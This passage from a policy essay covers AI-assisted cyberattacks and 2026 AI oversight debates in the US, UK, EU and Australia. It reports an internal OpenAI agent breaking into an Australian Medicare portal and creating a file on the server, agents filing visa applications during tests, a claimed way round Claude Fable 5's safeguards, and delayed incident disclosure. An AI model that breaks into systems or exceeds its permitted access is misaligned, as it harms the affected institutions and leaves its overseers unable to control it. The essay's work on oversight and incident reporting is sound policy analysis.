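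The hiring provision is better targeted because it should bring more cybersecurity specialists into government. But they would mainly help federal agencies, and the utility would still have one technician.

### Britain's measures of October 2026

On 12 October the British government announced it would expand its use of frontier AI to defend public services. Two pilots had already helped it find and fix more than a thousand "potential cyber vulnerabilities" in government systems and detect possible threats, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

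The summary at the top of the announcement omits the word "potential", which matters because a potential vulnerability may turn out to be harmless. The announcement also does not break the total down by severity. Still, the British figure covers flaws that officials have dealt with in systems the government runs itself, so it is a better measure of improved security than a count of findings would be. The US government has published nothing comparable for Gold Eagle.

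Other measures were still plans. The government would examine whether to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities against AI-related risks, including AI systems that escape human control. It would also look at how organisations could report near misses. The NCSC and UK AISI were working out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents. Such an incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

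### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

Six weeks later, attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people. The department detected the incident on the night of Thursday 26 November and took some services offline as a precaution. By Saturday it had confirmed a deliberate attempt to get into its systems, and several services were still down, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). Payments continued as normal. The department said it had no evidence that anyone had obtained personal data, but it was still investigating.

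On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. The government has not said who the attackers were, which tools they used or what the tools did. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) rightly warns that Burnham's assessment is not a completed forensic finding. AI might have run most of the attack or only helped someone write a convincing email.

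The statement fits a wider pattern. The NCSC had reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks, in which attackers connect AI models to ordinary hacking tools. The combined system plans an attack, examines the results and adjusts its next attempt. According to the NCSC, the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the weaknesses they exploited were not new and the tools did not give attackers new abilities.

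If the same was true at the department, an ordinary patch or better access controls might have stopped the attackers. But officials have not disclosed how the attackers got in, and the lessons would be different if they used a stolen password rather than an old software flaw. Burnham ordered an expert-led review of the attack and a rapid assessment of cyber defences across the government, which may establish how it happened.

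Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, had warned earlier in November that Britain would probably face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure by 2028. His forecast was about ransomware attacks on operators of essential services, so the attack on the department doesn't confirm it.

### Who will read all the reports?

In April the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, told companies to expect a flood of vulnerabilities and patches. It warned that security teams would "likely be overwhelmed" in the near term, according to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026). Open-source maintainers have the same problem with fewer people, because many are volunteers.

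Anthropic's OSS Scanner, launched on 8 October, scans a project only when its maintainers request it and leaves them to sort through the results. Anthropic has also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked to receive everything in bulk. This is much fairer than sending thousands of reports to people who never wanted them, but it doesn't reduce the work. Anthropic's own staff could not check all its findings, and a volunteer is in a worse position to do so.

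Another answer is to pay professionals to fix the flaws. Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM, runs a project called Lightwell that checks reported flaws in open-source software and writes patches for them. It repaired more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java components after its launch in June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (2026). Red Hat and IBM say they have committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers. All these figures come from the companies, and they don't show how many customers have installed the patches. Still, Lightwell's total is higher than the 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger, which suggests that it helps to employ people whose job includes making the repairs.

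### Can defenders trust a patch written by AI?

An agent might repair the meter program by making it keep only the first eight digits of any longer entry. This blocks the exploit, so an automated test that only repeats the attack would pass the patch. But a customer who accidentally types a ninth digit would be billed for the wrong amount of water. The correct patch would reject the entry and ask for another.

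A good set of tests would catch this mistake, but many older programs don't have one. Someone who understands the program therefore has to review the change, which takes more of the maintainer's time. Short deadlines make the problem worse, because an agency with three days to install a patch has little time to test it.

Red Hat works with the original project to make sure a fix is technically acceptable, then builds the corrected software itself and signs it digitally. The signature lets a customer confirm who built the patch and that nobody has altered it since. It can't show that the patch is correct, so the review with the original project is still needed.

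### Systems that can't be patched

Many organisations run an old version of a program because a newer one would break something else. Even if the maintainer fixes the latest version, these organisations can't use the patch. Lightwell's engineers backport the fix, which means adapting it to the version the customer runs. AI could make this cheaper, because the engineers already know what the flaw is and what a correct repair looks like.

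The companies offer this service to selected business customers, and its early users include Bank of America, JPMorganChase and Visa. A small water utility is unlikely to be selected. Backporting also can't help with a pump controller whose manufacturer has gone out of business or never provided a way to update it.

The owner of such a device can still disconnect it from the internet, limit who can reach it and watch for unusual activity. CISA's directive takes the same approach by making internet exposure one of its four criteria. These steps can protect a device for years while the owner saves for a replacement, and they don't require a frontier model. But they don't remove the flaw, and an attacker who gets into the company's network another way may still reach the device.

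### Dependence on a few suppliers

Ji asked whether OpenAI and Anthropic should be "essentially, in charge" of partnerships between governments and companies on cybersecurity. Anthropic decides who may join Glasswing and on what terms, whereas public bodies have traditionally shared in such decisions. A company could favour its own customers, change its prices or withdraw a model. Governments can also interrupt access to a model, as the NSA found when it temporarily lost access to Mythos 5.

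The dependence is greatest for work that only one or two models can do. Garrity argues that AI's usefulness for finding vulnerabilities goes well beyond any single frontier model, and curl's maintainers had used several other tools before they tried Mythos Preview. An organisation that can switch between models is therefore less exposed than one that builds its defences around a single supplier. Open-weight models are a useful reserve because nobody can withdraw a copy already running on a defender's own machines. They are weaker at the most difficult work, but may be good enough for sorting through logs or adapting a known patch.

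### The information-sharing law

Much of this cooperation relies on companies telling each other and the government about attacks. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from some legal liability when they share signs of an attack or ways to stop it. Congress set the law to expire on 30 September 2025 and has since extended it to 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The latest extension was part of a temporary funding bill (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, September 2026).

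The government's cyber information-sharing law has already lapsed twice, according to *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), an article on the small news site Bureaucracy Times. As of 23 November, it was still due to expire on 11 December.

The House has passed a ten-year extension as part of its annual defence bill. It would also require the government to be able to share warnings in real time and would update the law to cover AI used for cybersecurity. On 1 November, a coalition of 35 business associations, including those representing banks, hospitals and water utilities, urged Congress to keep the extension in the final bill.

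The obstacles in the Senate have little to do with cybersecurity. In July Democrats blocked debate on the defence bill, citing the president's military actions involving Iran and the bill's overall cost. Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

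If the law lapsed again, companies could still share information, but their lawyers would have more reason to advise against it or to review each warning first. If a warning about an attack in progress were delayed by a few days, it could arrive too late to help. Repeated short extensions cause some of the same problems, because a company has to decide whether to build a sharing system around legal protection that may end within weeks.

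## Is voluntary testing enough?

In the United States and Britain, developers can decline to give government testers an unreleased model. Those that take part can still release the model after a bad result, and they need not tell the public what the testers found. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that a voluntary scheme reaches the companies already inclined to cooperate but cannot constrain a developer that is reckless, is controlled by a foreign adversary, or later changes its mind.

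Developers may skip voluntary testing more often out of haste than defiance. *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI*, a commentary from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says it is easy to imagine a developer rushing a model to market instead of waiting for a federal process.

Officials may prefer silence too. A week after Trump signed EO 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop reporting publicly on its assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026). If so, the instruction explains CAISI's silence about American models better than pressure from a developer would. It can't have covered everything, though, because CAISI published its joint report on the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July.

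### The advantages of asking

A voluntary scheme is quick to set up. The agencies finished the framework under EO 14409 in about two months, while Congress still had not given CAISI a basis in law by December. Officials can also revise such a scheme as models change, without waiting for a vote in Congress.

Voluntary agreements have also given testers access to unreleased models, sometimes with the safeguards removed. That is more access than the American state laws described below provide, since they mainly require developers to produce documents.

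The claim that voluntary testing makes companies more candid is harder to prove. A company that volunteers a model can discuss a weakness it only partly understands with testers without admitting that it broke a rule. If the same conversation could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers would want to control what its engineers said. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent fits this argument, but it is only one example.

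Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) noted in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that a laboratory that takes part in voluntary testing releases its model later than one that doesn't. They were writing about the draft order, with its 90 days of access, and thought the delay was worthwhile. Seventeen days before the government suspended a model, they also warned that without an orderly process the White House would improvise one under pressure after an AI-based cyber threat arrived.

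### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as a public version of Mythos 5, with stronger safeguards on the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards in the weeks before launch, and none found a universal jailbreak.

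On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed EO 14409, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, by Ghaffary and Eastland, reports that the company now needed permission before any foreign national, in any country, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality.

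The government said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but it also said the government's letter gave no details of the concern, so outsiders can't weigh the two accounts against each other.

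The department eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 for government-approved organisations on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. In a letter that Bloomberg saw, he said the company had promised to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. Neither side explained what Anthropic had changed in Fable 5.

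This was the first known American use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Ghaffary and Eastland report that it raised legal questions about whether the government can use export controls this way. The clause in EO 14409 that rules out licensing did not bar the move, because it limits only the order's own section on testing.

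OpenAI soon faced a milder version of the same pressure. At the government's request, it first released GPT-5.6 Sol as a preview to partners the administration had approved. But the company said it didn't believe such a process "should become the long-term default", Gold reports.

Officials delayed or interrupted the release of two leading companies' models within a month, without a licensing law. These accounts don't cite a government test result as the reason in either case. No developer has publicly described refusing a review under the framework that followed, but the list of participants is secret, so a refusal could easily go unnoticed.

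The events of June give developers mixed evidence on whether to cooperate with the government. Weeks of testing with the government had not protected Anthropic, but the company got its models back on sale by working closely with officials.

### When the government is also a customer

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began earlier and was unrelated to testing. In March 2026, after talks on a contract failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. The government also ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Tillipman writes that a court had temporarily blocked both measures by late June and that the litigation was continuing.

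The dispute showed other developers how much a quarrel with the government could hurt them, though it isn't evidence that the government punishes companies for declining a test. Within days of the signing of EO 14409, OpenAI said it would give officials early access to its covered models. Tillipman thinks companies welcomed an order that can't compel them partly because they want to sell to the government.

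She expects government purchasing to gradually turn the voluntary scheme into a requirement. An agency buying an AI service might give bidders extra credit if their model has gone through the government's review. Bidders without the review would start to lose, so more of them would join. Eventually the agency would make the review a minimum condition, because nearly every bidder would already meet it. The rules for cloud computing followed a similar path. The FedRAMP programme began as guidance on how agencies should approve cloud services, became a practical requirement for selling to them, and was later written into law.

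Contractors can pass such conditions on to their suppliers. A small developer whose model runs inside a contractor's help-desk software might have to join the scheme to keep that customer, even if it has never sold directly to the government.

This is a forecast, and Tillipman cites no contract that already requires participation. A government is also entitled to ask for tests of what it buys. Her stronger objection is that a company could lose business because of a classified threshold it can't see or effectively challenge. She proposes that CAISI publish common standards and accredit outside testers, and that the NSA supply secret threat details in a confidential annex. Officials would keep their bargaining power, but its use would be easier to contest.

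### Could officials punish a company through its partners?

Under EO 14409, the government can help choose the trusted partners that receive a model early. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that this discretion could allow "weaponization against companies that have any sort of conflict with the administration" (Vigliarolo, 2026, *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*). He made the same complaint about the lack of clear criteria for what counts as a covered model, but still considered the order a step in the right direction.

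Officials could use this discretion against companies seeking access to a model or against its developer. They could keep a disfavoured bank off the list while its competitors used the new model to repair their systems. They could also object to a disfavoured developer's chosen partners until it missed its launch date. The order gives them no power to enforce such an objection, but after what happened in June, a developer might not want to ignore one.

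A separate article in Just Security raises the possibility that a model would never reach the public, because the order sets no limit on how long the government and a few partners may keep it to themselves. The developer would have to agree, and most companies want to sell their models widely, though a model built mainly for hacking might be an exception.

The administration has already approved partners for GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5. None of these accounts describes officials rejecting an organisation for political reasons.

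### What do compulsory laws require?

The European Union's AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would. It must also reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model, evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

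Two American states have passed lighter laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows it closely but gives developers less time to report incidents.

| Law | Trigger | Who tests | Disclosure | Maximum fine | Does it cover hacking? |
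|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | The developer; the Commission may run its own evaluation | Serious incidents and technical documents to the Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, including help given to human attackers |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties need revenue above $500 million | The developer | Framework and model reports to the public; incidents to the state, usually within 15 days | $1 million per violation | Partly: cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight |
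| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California's | The developer | Framework to the public; incidents to the state within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Similar to California's |

The state laws are compulsory, but neither requires companies to submit a model to a government tester. Officials will learn more about how well an unreleased model can hack from CAISI's voluntary agreements than from a company's published framework. California's law also targets catastrophes, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Its provision on cyberattacks would not cover a criminal gang that used a model step by step to rob a water company, because people would be directing the attack.

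The laws use computing power as a trigger because a developer knows the figure before releasing a model and a regulator can check it without a secret benchmark. But computing power is a poor measure of hacking ability. A smaller model trained heavily on security work could be more dangerous than a larger one that is good at translation. EO 14409 uses hacking ability directly, which matches the risk better, but somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the order covers it.

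### The accord of September 2026

Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, the accord calls for internal controls, risk assessments and outside reviews of their models' capabilities and behaviour, and cyberattacks are among its main concerns. Meta and Nvidia were not among the five developers with CAISI agreements in May. Microsoft has such an agreement but did not sign the accord.

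On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on dates, which CNA reported from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will introduce controls against models entering systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls.
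- By the same day, each "will aim to have" an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

These controls address a weakness in testing before release, because an auditor that stays with a company can examine models the company uses only internally. Much depends on details the dates don't settle, such as what the auditor may see and whether it reports to anyone besides the company paying it. The accord appears to have no legal force, so a company that missed a date might suffer only embarrassment. One that falsely claimed to have met it could face action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which pursues deceptive business practices.

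Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the FTC, the Pentagon's head of technology and the head of the federal personnel office. The force has 120 days to make recommendations, so they are due in the first half of February 2027. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, a working group under Clayton and Sean Cairncross oversees how the accord is carried out, but this role did not give the group new powers over the companies.

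The task force's most concrete work is on incidents. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology, is to develop ways for laboratories to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Clayton has cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he said the group was considering mandatory reporting and that a developer is responsible if its product hacks a website. Mandatory reporting is hard to reconcile with Trump's position, since El Cronista reports that he has ruled out federal AI regulation. It might survive as an exception or become another voluntary promise.

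### The Medicare breach and Australia's response

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The agent lacked a public model's usual safeguards. It read internal program files and created a small test file on the server, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

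| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Australian staff see the email | 84 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

A legal deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been obliged to report within 72 hours of recording the breach, the email would have arrived by 15 August, 26 days earlier. The agent's actions would still have gone unnoticed for up to 54 days, and only better monitoring could have prevented that. The news then took nine days to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office, so the government also needs a contact point that somebody watches.

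OpenAI's Jason Kwon told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted more facts, and had learned to give notice even with partial information. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents misbehaved. This strongly supports a duty to report, because victims otherwise depend on the developer choosing to search its own records and tell them.

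In November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach. Australia plans mandatory safety and security standards, reporting deadlines, and a regulator that can evaluate models independently and impose penalties, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from those penalties. This sensibly addresses the worry about candour, provided the protection doesn't excuse carelessness before the incident.

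The review also proposed a crime of "failure to prevent" for companies that develop a model that engages in harmful activity and do not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. Officials are still considering it. A court would have to decide which steps count as reasonable when even government testers have accidentally released agents onto the internet.

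An Australian parliamentary committee separately proposed independent audits, with experts inside the companies who would report risks to the government. It also wanted Australia's signals intelligence agency to get early access to new models from companies that train frontier models there, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. The early-access condition would be easy to enforce but would not cover companies that train their models abroad and only sell them in Australia.

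Neither EO 14409 nor a compulsory version of it would have caught the Medicare agent, because OpenAI's model was still in training. A law meant to prevent similar breaches has to cover a developer's internal use of its models as well as their release.

### The arguments over compulsion

Just Security makes the best case for compulsory testing of hacking ability in particular. Experts dispute how to measure whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but testers can check directly whether an exploit works. The order has already created a benchmark, so in this view only political will is missing. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had suggested vetting models before release "just like an FDA drug" (the FDA is the agency that approves American medicines).

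A model that produces a working exploit in a test has shown that it has the skill, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the skill. A developer can also change a model after the test, whereas a drug has a fixed formula. These problems matter most if officials can block a release, and less if the law only requires developers to submit models for testing.

Opponents of mandatory testing think it would do too much harm. In June, the White House said that oversight of all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation" (Fortune, 2026). In *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute attributes American leadership to innovation rather than precautionary rules, and praises Trump's executive order for rejecting formal licensing.

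Compulsory testing could also delay releases if every model had to wait for a centre with a budget of $10 million a year. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. Congress could set a deadline after which developers may release a model anyway, but a shortage of testers would then mean weaker tests.

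Some developers now want compulsory rules. OpenAI asked Congress for them in September and told the Australian inquiry it would welcome mandatory incident reporting. According to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*, Anthropic had already told the US government in March 2025 that developers should have to test their systems if evidence showed critical national security risks, while Google warned against overly broad disclosure rules.

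Large companies can afford testing and legal staff more easily than small competitors, so their support for rules is partly self-interested. Even while protesting against the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It has a reason to want such a process that has little to do with its competitors, because the process would restrain officials as well as companies. But it would restrain officials only if Congress also limited the use of export controls to block releases, since otherwise the Commerce Department could send another private letter.

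The evidence from 2026 supports a duty to report incidents more strongly than a power to block releases. Reporting doesn't delay a model, and the Medicare case shows what can happen without a deadline. The case for compulsory access for testers falls between the two. It would prevent a reluctant developer from withholding access, but it would take time and might reduce candour. A power to block releases would need a public standard, a way to appeal and a more reliable threshold than a handful of test runs can provide.

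### Open-weight and foreign models

Compulsory testing would be most useful for American open-weight models, which the voluntary framework reportedly leaves out. A law could require a test before the developer publishes a model's parameters. After publication, a regulator could do little more than fine the developer or tell hosting companies to remove the model.

Rules are harder to enforce against foreign developers. The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a covered model on the European market, including Chinese companies and developers of open-weight models with systemic risk. A company with staff and customers in Europe has reason to comply, but one that only posts its model online may have little there from which the Commission could collect a fine. An attacker can also download the model from somewhere else.

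An American law would have the same weakness. The government could keep a Chinese model out of its own agencies and discourage businesses from using it, but a criminal group would ignore both measures. Strict rules at home could even lead some lawful users to choose foreign open models, as Hugging Face's investigators did when American safeguards blocked their work. Whether testing is voluntary or required, CAISI and UK AISI can test such models only once they are public, and the results mainly help defenders judge how much time they have left.
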